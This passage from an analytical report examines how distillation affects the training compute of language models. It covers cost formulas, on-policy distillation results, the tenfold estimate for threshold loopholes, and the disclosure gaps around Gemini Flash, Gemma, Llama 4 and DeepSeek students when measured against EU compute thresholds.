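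The law has limits that matter for students near the frontier. It predicts loss on web text, and the training data was too narrow for a proper test of reasoning. Some students did better than weak teachers. The formula as printed cannot reproduce this because it adds only positive terms to the teacher's loss. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to hold for training on written answers, citing DeepSeek's students as an example, but did not test this.

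The Apple findings may not fully apply to students distilled from R1. In the Apple experiments, teacher and student learn from the same kind of text, so more text could teach the student anything the teacher could. R1 learned through reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning that are rare on the web. A student that imitates R1 may gain something that ordinary training on web text would teach very slowly, in which case ordinary training could need a much larger compute budget to catch up.

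### How many students pay for a teacher

Let T be the compute used to train the teacher, s the compute for each distilled student (including running the teacher), and c the compute for an equally good model trained from scratch. Distilling n students takes T + ns, and training n models from scratch takes nc. Distillation uses less when

n > T / (c − s)

If s is as large as c, no number of students repays the teacher.

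Suppose that a 70-billion-parameter teacher was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and that an 8-billion-parameter student distilled on 2 trillion tokens is as good as a model of the same size trained from scratch on 15 trillion. The second assumption favors distillation and is only for illustration.

- Training the teacher: T = 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- Training one student: 6 × 8 billion × 2 trillion = 0.96 × 10^23
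- Running the teacher for one student: 2 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 2.8 × 10^23
- One distilled student in all: s = 3.76 × 10^23
- One model from scratch: c = 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23

Counting the teacher, distillation saves compute overall when the number of students, n, exceeds 6.3 × 10^24 / 3.44 × 10^23, or 18.3, so the developer needs at least 19 students. If all the students train on the same text, the developer can run the teacher once and store its probabilities, which reduces the number needed to 11. The table gives the totals in units of 10^24 FLOP.

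| Number of models | From scratch | Distilled, running the teacher each time | Distilled, storing the teacher's probabilities | Student-only compute of the distilled models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 6.68 | 6.68 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 7.20 | 10.06 | 7.54 | 0.96 |
| 11 | 7.92 | 10.44 | 7.64 | 1.06 |
| 19 | 13.68 | 13.44 | 8.40 | 1.82 |
| 50 | 36.00 | 25.10 | 11.38 | 4.80 |

How much compute distillation saves depends on how much of the teacher's compute is counted. One student's own training took 7.5 times less compute than training an equally good model from scratch. Including the compute used to run the teacher reduces the saving to 1.9 times. If the teacher's training is also included, the student took nine times more compute than the model trained from scratch. The student-only figure is just below the EU's guideline of 10^23 FLOP, while the figure for the model trained from scratch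 is well above it.

The result depends heavily on how much text the student needs. If the student needed 4 trillion tokens to match the model trained from scratch, s would be 7.5 × 10^23, which is more than c. Every student would then take more compute to distill than to train from scratch, unless the developer stored the teacher's probabilities.

A developer that wants the teacher as a product has to train it either way, so T drops out of the comparison and distillation saves compute from the first student if s is below c. NVIDIA's 1.8-fold saving on the Minitron family depends on the assumption that the teacher would be trained anyway. When the teacher's weights are public, n also includes every student that anyone else trains, so the teacher's developer may never know n.

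### When the teacher scores the student's own attempts

Both kinds of distillation described so far usually train the student on text that someone else wrote. When the student later writes its own answer and makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it ends up in a situation that its training never covered, and the errors can build up. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the training text and the teacher score it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a report from an American AI company, describes the procedure:

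1. The student writes answers to a set of prompts, and the software records the probability it gave to each token it chose.
2. The teacher reads the answers and computes its own probability for each of those tokens.
3. Each token receives the score log p − log q, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's.
4. An update of the kind used in reinforcement learning makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

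In the earlier example about tea, student B gave "hat" a probability of 0.25 and the teacher gave it 0.05. If student B writes "hat", the score is ln(0.05/0.25), or −1.61. If it writes "mug", to which it gave 0.05 and the teacher gave 0.25, the score is +1.61. The average score over the student's own choices is the negative of a Kullback–Leibler divergence with the two models' roles swapped, so training reduces that divergence.

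Reinforcement learning on math problems typically gives the student one reward for a whole answer, which doesn't show which step went wrong. The teacher's scores are more specific. In one example, a student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher penalized the words that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from the preceding text.

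The best-known measurement of the saving comes from Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The Qwen team took an 8-billion-parameter student that had already learned from teachers' written answers and continued its training in two ways. The third column below gives the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Training of the 8B student | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2024, 64 attempts (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | GPU-hours |
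|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 | 90.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 90.0 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation reached higher scores than reinforcement learning in a tenth of the chip time. The Qwen team points out that reinforcement learning did not raise the number of problems the student solved at least once in 64 attempts, which suggests that it made the student more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Distillation raised that number only from 27 to 28 out of 30.

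The 1,800 hours do not include the teacher's training. By the reuse formula, each student saves 17,920 − 1,800 = 16,120 GPU-hours, so if the teacher's reinforcement learning had taken 100,000 hours, it would take seven students to offset it. The true number would be somewhat lower, because the distilled student is also better than the one it replaces.

Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce the result and counted FLOP as well. It started from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on 400,000 written answers from QwQ-32B, which scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% with 8.2 × 10^19 FLOP for the student and 8.4 × 10^19 for the teacher. Reaching 70% by fine-tuning on more written answers would have needed about 2 million prompts, with an additional 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP to train the student and 3.4 × 10^21 to generate the answers. The saving is ninefold if the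 written answers already exist and about thirtyfold if someone has to generate them.

The thirtyfold figure depends on a score extrapolated from the trend in smaller runs, because no one trained the 2-million-prompt model. It also leaves out the compute used to fine-tune the model that both routes start from. Including that compute in both totals reduces the saving to between 3.4 and 4.4 times. The teacher in the experiment was another 8-billion-parameter model, which worked slightly better than the 32-billion one, but Thinking Machines Lab counted the compute of the larger model. Both routes are kinds of distillation, so we can't tell from this comparison how much compute a teacher saves over having none.

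Even a large saving in the last stage of training barely changes the student's total compute. If the base model here took at least as much compute as the base model for DeepSeek's 7B student, avoiding 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP of fine-tuning lowers the student-only total by less than 0.2%. On-policy distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to produce a capable student for someone who already has a base model and a teacher, but it is unlikely to change whether a model falls above or below a legal threshold.

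Savings in chip time can also differ from savings in FLOP. Thinking Machines Lab puts the ninefold saving at closer to eighteenfold in GPU-hours, because chips can score many tokens at once but must generate them one after another. Timings in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) fit this explanation. Replacing one 4-billion-parameter teacher with three scoring models, one of them twice that size, lengthened each training step only from 868 to 1,043 seconds, because generating the student's outputs took most of the time.

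Some later claims are larger. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that on-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns from a version of itself, takes 50 to 100 times less compute than reinforcement learning to reach equal reasoning performance. This is weaker evidence than the two measurements above, because the guide takes the figure from other people's experiments and the figure depends partly on the shorter texts and smaller batches that the method allows. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a set of notes on newer research, also describes the method's token-by-token scores as surprisingly brittle on long tasks.

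Developers have adopted the technique anyway. Alibaba trains its small image-and-text models first on teachers' answers and then on-policy, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's flagship Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialized teachers. Its whole-chain compute has to include the training of every teacher, although a base model shared by several teachers is counted only once.

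### The tenfold estimate and its basis

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that distillation and similar techniques can produce a model about as capable as its teacher with up to ten times less compute. They suggest lowering the legal thresholds tenfold for such models, which in the EU would be from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP.

The figure is based on cases in which the student is up to about ten times smaller than its teacher. Two of these cases involve BERT, a Google language model from 2018. It also depends on the assumption that a model ten times smaller takes up to ten times less compute to reach comparable capability.

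| Case | What the ratio compares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Orca, 13 billion parameters | Its training compute with that of ChatGPT, one of its teachers | 10 |
| TinyBERT | Its size with that of BERT, its teacher | 7.5 |
| DistilBERT | Its size with that of BERT, its teacher | 1.7 |
| MiniMA | Its training compute, apparently with that of its teacher, Llama 2 7B | 50 |
| MiniLLM | Training compute of distilled and ordinary models that perform equally well | 2.5 |
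| Kickstarting | Training steps an agent needs with teachers and without, at equal performance | 9.6 |
| Reincarnation | Compute to match an earlier agent, with and without reusing it | 10–15 |

These ratios measure different things. The last two have the most suitable baseline for a tenfold claim because they compare systems that perform equally well. But they come from reinforcement-learning agents, so they are only loose evidence about language models, which use most of their compute to predict text. Among the language models, only MiniLLM has an equal-performance baseline, and its saving is 60%, a factor of 2.5.

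Training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the size of the model, so a smaller model doesn't always save compute in proportion to its size. If both models train on the same amount of text, a model a tenth the size takes a tenth of the compute. If the amount of text shrinks in proportion to the model, as the common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter implies, the smaller model takes a hundredth. If the developer instead trains the small model on ten times more text, both models take the same compute. DistilBERT has 40% fewer parameters than BERT, but according to Epoch AI its training took only 3% of BERT's compute.

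DistilBERT also falls short of its teacher, keeping 97% of BERT's performance. That gap matters because the last few points of a benchmark score usually take a disproportionate share of the compute. In Xu and colleagues' runs from scratch, a model trained with half the compute of another scored 67.5% against 68.5%, so it kept more than 98% of the performance without a teacher. To judge a claim that a student keeps most of its teacher's ability at a fraction of the compute, we therefore need to know how much an ordinary model would keep with the same cut.

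The tenfold figure could therefore be too high or too low, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind it were not designed to measure compute savings. They leave out the teacher's compute, which is reasonable because they want to find out how far a student's own compute understates its ability. But the scaling law suggests that no single multiplier can describe the saving, which depends on the student's size and budget and disappears once the budget is large enough.

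### Finding an undistilled model with the same scores

Pistillo and Villalobos also cite a better measure, which Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI calls adjusted compute. It is the amount of compute needed to train a model from scratch to the same level of performance. Dividing it by the compute the student actually took gives the saving. To estimate it:

1. Record the student's scores on several tests, with a fixed prompt and a fixed limit on the length of its answers.
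2. Train or find undistilled models at several levels of compute, with an architecture and data as close to the student's as possible, and run them on the same tests in the same way.
3. Find the amount of compute at which the undistilled models reach the student's score on each test.
4. Divide this by the student's compute, and say whether that figure is last-step, student-only or whole-chain.

Most published comparisons fall short at the second step. Qwen's reinforcement-learning baseline and Thinking Machines Lab's fine-tuning baseline had both already learned from a teacher's answers. DeepSeek's run without a teacher scored far below the student on AIME, and DeepSeek has not published the run's compute. If even the best undistilled model falls short of the student, its compute is only a lower limit for the ratio's numerator. With an older baseline, the ratio also includes general progress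 in training methods.

The answer will also vary from test to test. DeepSeek's 32B student was weaker on science questions, so a compute equivalent based on AIME alone would exaggerate its general ability.

The pruning experiments by Xu and colleagues involved no distillation, but they come close to meeting these conditions. The student they pruned from their own 8B model scored 66.3%. Based on interpolation between their runs from scratch, an ordinary model of the same design would need about 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP to reach that score. This is almost four times the compute used to retrain the student, but about half the student's total compute when its parent's training is included.

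## Small models from closed laboratories

To compare a distilled model with undistilled ones, we need to know its own training compute, which outsiders can't work out for many of the best small models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell small models that can score close to their largest ones, but they rarely publish parameter counts or the number of training tokens. These models might be the clearest examples of capability that training compute doesn't reflect, but for most of them it isn't certain that they were distilled.

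Before using such a case, it is worth checking the source of the claim that the model had a teacher. Some developers have said so outright. For other models, outsiders infer it from vague wording or release dates, and for some there is no evidence.

| Model | Evidence of a teacher | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (Google, open weights) | Stated, teacher unnamed | Published | Published |
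| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta, open weights) | Stated, teacher named | Published | Over 30 trillion for the whole Llama 4 data mixture |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Stated, teacher unnamed | Not published | Not published |
| Gemma 4 (Google, open weights) | Implied by Google | Published | Not published |
| Gemini 3 Flash and later Flash models (Google) | Inferred by outsiders | Not published | Not published |
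| OpenAI's mini models, Anthropic's smaller Claude models | Unknown | Not published | Not published |

### Google's statements about Gemini Flash

Google describes its use of distillation most clearly in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its report on that family of models. Models of "Flash size and below" are trained with distillation, as the Gemini 1.5 series was, and learn from a teacher model's next-token probabilities. Storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary would take too much space, so Google keeps only a limited number, k, at each position in the text. This still multiplies the stored data by k, but Google considers it worthwhile because the small models improve so much. Google doesn't quantify the improvement or name the teacher in that passage.

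The wording for later Flash models is looser. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes 3 Flash as "built off of the Gemini 3 Pro reasoning foundation". The architecture entry in the company's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* model card says the model "is based on Gemini 3 Pro". Google DeepMind's newer cards refer back to earlier Flash models instead. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) refers to 3 Flash, and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers to 3.6 Flash.

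"Based on" could mean that Google trained the smaller model on Pro's outputs, trained it separately using Pro's design and data, or made it by pruning Pro's weights, as NVIDIA does with Minitron. Pro's pre-training counts toward the smaller model's student-only compute only if Google reused Pro's weights.

Google had a stronger, unreleased model that could have taught its released Flash models. Engadget's *Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash rivals 'large flagship models'* (2026) reports that when Google launched 3.5 Flash in May 2026, it said it was already using the larger 3.5 Pro internally. Shao's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that by early September, after those four releases, 3.5 Pro was still not out. But access to a stronger model doesn't show that Google used it as a teacher, and the model cards point to older Flash models.

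Google also sells distillation to customers. Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service* lets them train 2.5 Flash on 3.1 Pro's answers and raw reasoning, which ordinary fine-tuning on final answers leaves out. The service shows that Google has the tools for distillation and that a laboratory can train its own student models on material that outsiders never see. It does not show how Google trained its own Flash models.

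Gemini 3 Flash is still the most striking case on capability. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Flash* gives it a score of 152 on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The Google model released a month earlier, Gemini 3 Pro judging by its date, has 153. The highest score among the listed rivals is 157, for an OpenAI model from the same month. Flash led Pro by 34% to 31% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 3 Flash with Pro-level performance, rolling out now* (2025) also describes the two as comparable.

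Google markets Gemini 3 Flash as the lighter option, but it was about level with the flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, and near the frontier. Its training could have taken 10^24 FLOP, or it could have taken more than 10^25, in which case the EU threshold would apply even without counting the teacher's compute. Even the belief that 3 Flash is much smaller than 3 Pro rests mainly on its name, price and speed.

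### Gemma, where the student's compute can be counted

The figures for Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, are the best substitute for the missing Gemini figures. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that Google distilled all four sizes, and it gives the parameter and token counts for each. The compute column below uses the usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, and covers only pre-training because Google doesn't give token counts for the later stages.

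| Gemma 3 model | Parameters | Tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | MMLU-Pro (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.0 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| 4B | 3.9 billion | 4 trillion | 9.3 × 10^22 | 43.6 | 30.8 |
| 12B | 11.8 billion | 12 trillion | 8.5 × 10^23 | 60.6 | 40.9 |
| 27B | 27.0 billion | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 | 67.5 | 42.4 |

The 4B model is just under the EU's guideline of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, but counting post-training or attention compute could put it over. Within the family, scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rise with the student's training compute even though every model had a teacher. Student-only compute therefore ranks models made by one recipe quite well, but it is harder to use for comparing them with models made in other ways.

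The 27B model's compute advantage over other developers' models depends on which model it is compared with. Arena is a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, and the votes are converted into chess-style ratings. In March 2025 the 27B model had a preliminary rating of 1338, compared with 1318 for DeepSeek-V3 and 1269 for Llama 3.1 405B. It used about two thirds as much pre-training compute as V3 and a sixteenth as much as the Llama model. The Llama model was older, so the 16-fold difference partly reflects progress unrelated to distillation.

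Arena also measures what people like in a chat, and the 27B model does less well on some other tests. Google calls it comparable to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is true on the MATH problems (89.0% against 86.5%) but not on GPQA Diamond (42.4% against 59.1%) or SimpleQA, a test of factual recall (10.0% against 24.9%).

Its predecessor, Gemma 2 27B, was the same size, was trained on slightly less text, and had an Arena rating of 1220. Since the student's compute hardly changed, most of the 118-point gain must have come from something else. Google changed the data mixture and the post-training, among other things, and the two ratings aren't enough to separate their effects.

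What the Gemma 3 figures leave out is the teacher. *Gemma 2* (2024) already had smaller models learning from a large model's probabilities. For Gemma 3, Google sampled 256 tokens at each position from a vocabulary of about 262,000 and trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for those. Over 14 trillion tokens that comes to about 3.6 quadrillion probabilities. If the teacher had 100 billion active parameters, computing them would have taken

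2 × 100 billion × 14 trillion = 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP,

more than the 27B student's own pre-training. The 100 billion is only an illustration, because Google names neither the teacher nor its size, so there is no whole-chain figure for Gemma 3.

Google tested how the choice of teacher matters by training the same student with a small teacher and with a large one. The small teacher worked better for short training runs and the large one for long runs. This fits the finding by Busbridge and colleagues that a stronger student can make use of a stronger teacher. It also suggests that a laboratory with a very large teacher benefits most from it in long, compute-heavy student runs.

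Training compute is harder to estimate for the newest generation because Google published parameter counts but no token count. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes "a similar pre-training as Gemma 3", which implies distillation without stating it. The largest model has 30.7 billion parameters, so each trillion training tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If Google again used 14 trillion tokens, the total is about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 54 trillion tokens.

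Google also reports that it trained that model on 10,240 of its TPU chips, but not for how long. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, the 14-trillion-token run would take about a week and the 54-trillion-token run about four weeks. Both durations are plausible, so the chip count doesn't narrow the range.

In June 2026 Gemma 4 31B had an Arena rating of 1451, against 1508 for the top-rated model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A gap of that size means that voters would prefer the leader only about 58% of the time. The smallest Gemma 4 model, with an effective 2.3 billion parameters, roughly matches Gemma 3 27B, according to Google. It is slightly ahead on GPQA Diamond (43.4% against 42.4%) and behind on MMLU-Pro (60.0% against 67.6%). Google distilled both models, so the use of distillation does not by itself explain the tenfold cut in parameters. One difference is that Gemma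 4 models can reason at length before answering.

### Llama 4 Maverick and its unreleased teacher

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is the only case here with a named teacher of known size. Meta states in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) that it "codistilled" Maverick from Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. Maverick uses 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters on each token, and Behemoth uses 288 billion of nearly 2 trillion. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) also explains that the loss combines the actual next token with the teacher's probabilities, and that the weight on each changes during training.

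Training Behemoth already required it to make predictions on its training text, and Meta used codistillation to reuse those predictions as Maverick's targets. Meta ran Behemoth separately only on text in Maverick's training data that Behemoth's training had not covered. Running Behemoth separately on all of Maverick's text would have taken 2 × 288 / (6 × 17), or 5.6, times as much compute as training Maverick. Most of the compute for running the teacher is therefore already part of the teacher's training and should be counted only once in the whole-chain total.

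Meta's announcement gives more than 30 trillion tokens for the overall data mixture and doesn't say how many Maverick saw. The missing number turns out not to matter for the EU's 10^25 threshold:

- Maverick would reach 10^25 FLOP only after about 98 trillion tokens, more than three times the reported mixture. At 30 trillion it took 3.1 × 10^24.
- Behemoth would pass 10^25 after 5.8 trillion tokens. At 30 trillion it would take 5.2 × 10^25.

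Meta's hardware figures support the second estimate. Meta trained Behemoth on 32,000 chips running at 390 trillion FLOP per second each, which together perform 10^25 FLOP in a little over nine days. So the student is below the threshold and the teacher is very probably above it. Meta had not released Behemoth when it published Maverick, and Lockwood writes in *Llama 4*, a page on a personal website, that Meta later abandoned Behemoth because it performed poorly. How the law treats a teacher that is never released is a separate question.

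The case is much weaker on capability. Meta says Maverick matches DeepSeek-V3 on reasoning and coding. V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the same as Maverick's if Maverick saw 30 trillion tokens. By that comparison, Maverick performs about as well as its own compute would predict, even though its teacher took perhaps 17 times as much compute to train. V3 isn't a clean baseline, because it learned from an early version of R1 in post-training. Still, proving that Maverick got a large hidden gain from its teacher would require a better comparison than Meta's.

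Maverick was not at the frontier either. An experimental version ranked second on Arena, but Meta released a different version, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a DeepLearning.AI news article. Behemoth itself trailed o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick (FP8)* lists a Capabilities Index score of 134 for a compressed version, 18 points below Gemini 3 Flash, which was released eight months later.

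### OpenAI's and Anthropic's smaller models

OpenAI's mini models and Anthropic's smaller Claude models belong in the "unknown" group until the developer states that a particular model had a teacher. Their scores alone can't show this. In the Arena ratings that Google published with Gemma 3, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting scored 1329, close to o1 at 1352, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 1309. Google listed parameter counts for the open models but left them blank for these three.

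A small model's success can easily mislead, as an older result shows. In the figures that Huang and colleagues used, OpenAI's o1-mini solved nine more AIME problems than o1-preview. If o1-mini was the smaller model, as its name suggests, it is very unlikely to have gained its lead by copying o1-preview's answers. Distillation from another model could explain the lead, but so could extra training in mathematics.

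GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, reportedly comes close to the company's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at about a fifth of the price. It would be a very interesting case if it had also taken about a fifth of the compute to train, but we can't infer that from the price.

### Why price, speed and names are weak evidence

Price is evidence of training compute mainly because a cheaper model probably has fewer active parameters, but its developer may have trained it on more text. Suppose a flagship has 100 billion active parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A model with a fifth of the active parameters takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP on the same text, but 1.2 × 10^25 if the developer trains it on 100 trillion tokens. A developer that expects millions of users might choose the longer training, because a small model costs less to run for every answer. A fivefold price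 gap is therefore compatible with either a fivefold gap in training compute or no gap.

The price gap depends on whether the buyer counts input or output tokens. The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* lists 3.6 Flash at $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, and 3.5 Flash-Lite at $0.30 and $2.50. Flash-Lite therefore costs a fifth as much for input and a third as much for output.

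The cost of a finished task also depends on how much the model writes. On DeepSWE, a set of software tasks, 3.6 Flash solved more tasks than 3.5 Flash and used 97,000 output tokens per task instead of 276,000. *Continuing to bring you our latest models* (Basu Mallick, Lall and colleagues, 2025) announced updates to the previous generation that cut output tokens by 24% for 2.5 Flash and 50% for 2.5 Flash-Lite. In independent tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), Gemma 4 31B wrote 39 million tokens and the slightly smaller Qwen3.5 27B wrote 98 million, although Qwen scored three points higher overall. These differences affect what a customer pays, but they don't show how much compute went into either model.

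Speed is no better as a guide. Google claims that 3.5 Flash produces text four times faster than other frontier models, and that what it presents as the same model runs up to 12 times faster in Google's own coding product, where engineers have tuned it further. Gemma 4 comes with small "drafter" networks that predict several tokens ahead, so the main model only has to check the predictions. Compressing the weights of Gemma 4 31B reduces the memory they need from 64 to 19 gigabytes. Drafting and compression both make a model cheaper or faster to run after the expensive part of its training is over.

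A mixture-of-experts design reduces compute by using only some of a model's parameters for each token. Google's *Gemma 4* announcement presents the 26-billion-parameter model as the fast one because it activates only 3.8 billion parameters per token. If it trained on as much text as the 31B model, it took about an eighth of the compute, yet it scored 82.3% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 84.3% for the 31B model. Both models apparently had a teacher, so the saving must come mostly from the design. The smaller number of active parameters makes more difference on harder tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where the 26B model scored 8.7% and the 31B model scored 19.5%.

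Names like Flash and Pro show where a model sits in a company's current lineup, and their meaning can change between generations. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 3.5 Flash Looks Good For How Fast It Is*, argues that 3.5 Flash isn't a true Flash model because it costs substantially more than 3 Flash. The higher price could mean that Google made the model larger, raised its margin, or both. Performance comparisons across generations are also hard to interpret. The Decoder reports that 3.6 Flash consistently beats 3.1 Pro for much less money, but 3.1 Pro is older, so the result also reflects whatever Google learned between the two releases.

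Some outsiders reason from hardware or dates instead. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of thezvi's post guesses that Google kept Gemini 3 Pro small enough to fit on one group of TPU chips. thezvi notes that 3.5 Flash has the same knowledge cutoff as 2.5 Flash, January 2025. Google might have kept building on an older pre-trained model, which would make the newer model's additional compute small, or it might equally have reused the old data for a new training run. Such clues can help outsiders decide what to ask the developer, but they don't establish how much compute a model used.

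### Conclusions an outsider can draw, and the missing disclosures

It is fair to conclude that Gemini 3 Flash nearly matched its developer's more expensive flagship model on an independent index, and that the developer had used distillation for earlier models of that class. These facts don't establish that training Gemini 3 Flash took less than 10^25 FLOP, or that distillation from a teacher model caused the result.

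Cases like this one may well be the strongest against measuring capability by the student's compute alone. A closed laboratory can use its best model as a teacher before anyone else has access to it. It can give the student full probabilities and raw reasoning throughout pre-training, whereas DeepSeek used its teacher only in the last thousandth of the student's compute. But the secrecy that gives the laboratory this advantage also hides the numbers needed to measure it. The missing evidence is no reason for regulators to feel reassured or for critics of compute thresholds to consider their case proven.

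A short list of disclosures would make these models usable as evidence:

- The student's total training compute, or its active parameters and tokens for every stage. For Gemma 4, the token count alone would be enough for a good estimate of pre-training.
- Whether training started from another model's weights, and which model's. This would settle what Google means by "based on".
- The teacher's identity and training compute, including for teachers the company never released.
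- What the student learned from (probabilities, written answers or hidden reasoning) and how many tokens the teacher scored or wrote.
- The scores of the same student trained on the same data without a teacher, even at a smaller scale.

The first disclosure shows whether a model is under a threshold, but only the last can show how much the teacher contributed. Companies may regard exact figures as trade secrets, but a range would often be enough. A statement that a student was trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and its teacher with more than 10^25 would reveal little about the design, and it would let a regulator test what is now only a suspicion about Gemini 3 Flash.

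## Testing whether a student is close to the frontier

A closed laboratory can hide how much compute went into a model, but anyone with access to the model can test what it does. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student is a good case to practise on. Its weights are public, and several outside groups have tested it. To judge whether a model like this is near the frontier:

1. Fix the date of the comparison and name the most capable model at that date.
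2. Use scores from an independent tester who ran both models.
3. Include tests that appeared after the student's training ended.
4. Test skills that the teacher's samples did not target.
5. Test the abilities that worry lawmakers, such as carrying out long tasks without supervision.

### The 32B student against o1

DeepSeek released the student on 20 January 2025, five weeks after OpenAI released o1. According to Epoch AI's *o1*, a page of test results, o1 ranked first of the 86 models that Epoch AI tracked at the time and now ranks 117th of 240. Epoch AI calculates that o1 led its Capabilities Index for only a little over three months, yet no other model since GPT-4 has led for as long.

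The table gives Epoch AI's own results in percent, taken from its *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B* for the student and its *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)* for the teacher. The mock AIME has practice problems in the style of the real exam. LiveBench covers subjects including coding, data analysis and mathematics, and BALROG is a set of games.

| Model | Released | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME | LiveBench | BALROG |
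|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B student | 20 Jan. 2025 | 64 | 56 | 46 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan. 2025 | 69 | 53 | – | – |
| o1 | 17 Dec. 2024 | 77 | 73 | 76 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 Oct. 2024 | 55 | 8 | 59 | 33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (probably) | 24 Sep. 2024 | 57 | 23 | – | 21 |
| o1-mini | 12 Sep. 2024 | 62 | 47 | 58 | – |
| Best score to date | – | 97 | 100 | 82 | 68 |

Epoch AI labels the comparison columns on these pages only by company and date, so they are easy to misread. The OpenAI column for December 2024 is o1, because the date and all three scores match o1's page. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview on the same day. Epoch AI's page *o1-preview* lists that model at 50% on GPQA Diamond and 31% on the mock AIME, so the column with 62% and 47% must be o1-mini. The date on the Anthropic column matches the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in DeepSeek's own comparison.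 The Google column could be Gemini 1.5 Flash rather than Pro, because Google updated both on the same day.

DeepSeek released R1 and all its students on the same day, so the DeepSeek column for January 2025 is also ambiguous. The column's 69% on GPQA Diamond is close to the 71.5% DeepSeek reports for R1 and higher than DeepSeek's figure for any student, so the model is almost certainly R1.

The student was 13 points behind o1 on GPQA Diamond, 17 on the mock AIME and 30 on LiveBench. DeepSeek reported a gap of only 6.6 points on AIME 2024. The student scored three points higher than R1 on the mock AIME. A lead that small may be chance, but it suggests the two models were close in contest mathematics.

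Epoch AI runs GPQA Diamond under standard conditions to check developers' claims. Its score for the student is slightly higher than DeepSeek's 62.1%, so there is no sign that DeepSeek inflated this score. The two sources differ more on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek lists it at 65.0%, ahead of the student, but Epoch AI measured 55%, nine points below its score for the student. Using one tester for both models avoids comparing scores obtained with different prompts or settings.

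GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score of 64% has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The student's two-point lead over o1-mini could therefore easily be due to chance, but its 13-point deficit to o1 is probably real.

### How much of the teacher's score a student keeps

Developers like to say what share of a teacher's performance a student keeps. On a multiple-choice test this flatters the student, because a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right. GPQA Diamond offers four options, so guessing earns 25% on average. The usual correction is

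corrected score = (score − 25) / (100 − 25)

This gives the student 39/75 (52%) and gives o1 52/75 (69%). The student's share of o1's score falls from 83% to 75%.

The correction matters most for weak models. In *UNICOMP*, a comparison of ways to make models smaller, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) tested the width-pruned Minitron student that NVIDIA made from Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 25.25% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 33.33% for the full-size Llama model.

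| Comparison on GPQA Diamond | Scores (%) | Share kept | Share kept after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B student and o1, Epoch AI's tests | 64 and 77 | 83% | 75% |
| 32B student and R1, Epoch AI's tests | 64 and 69 | 93% | 89% |
| 1.5B student and R1, DeepSeek's tests | 33.8 and 71.5 | 47% | 19% |
| Minitron 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, UniComp | 25.25 and 33.33 | 76% | 3% |

The Minitron student answered 50 of the 198 questions correctly, and guessing would give 49.5 on average. It has therefore shown no ability on this test, even though its raw score is about three quarters of the larger model's. Correcting both scores for guessing lowers that ratio to 3%, which is very uncertain because the larger model wasn't far above chance either.

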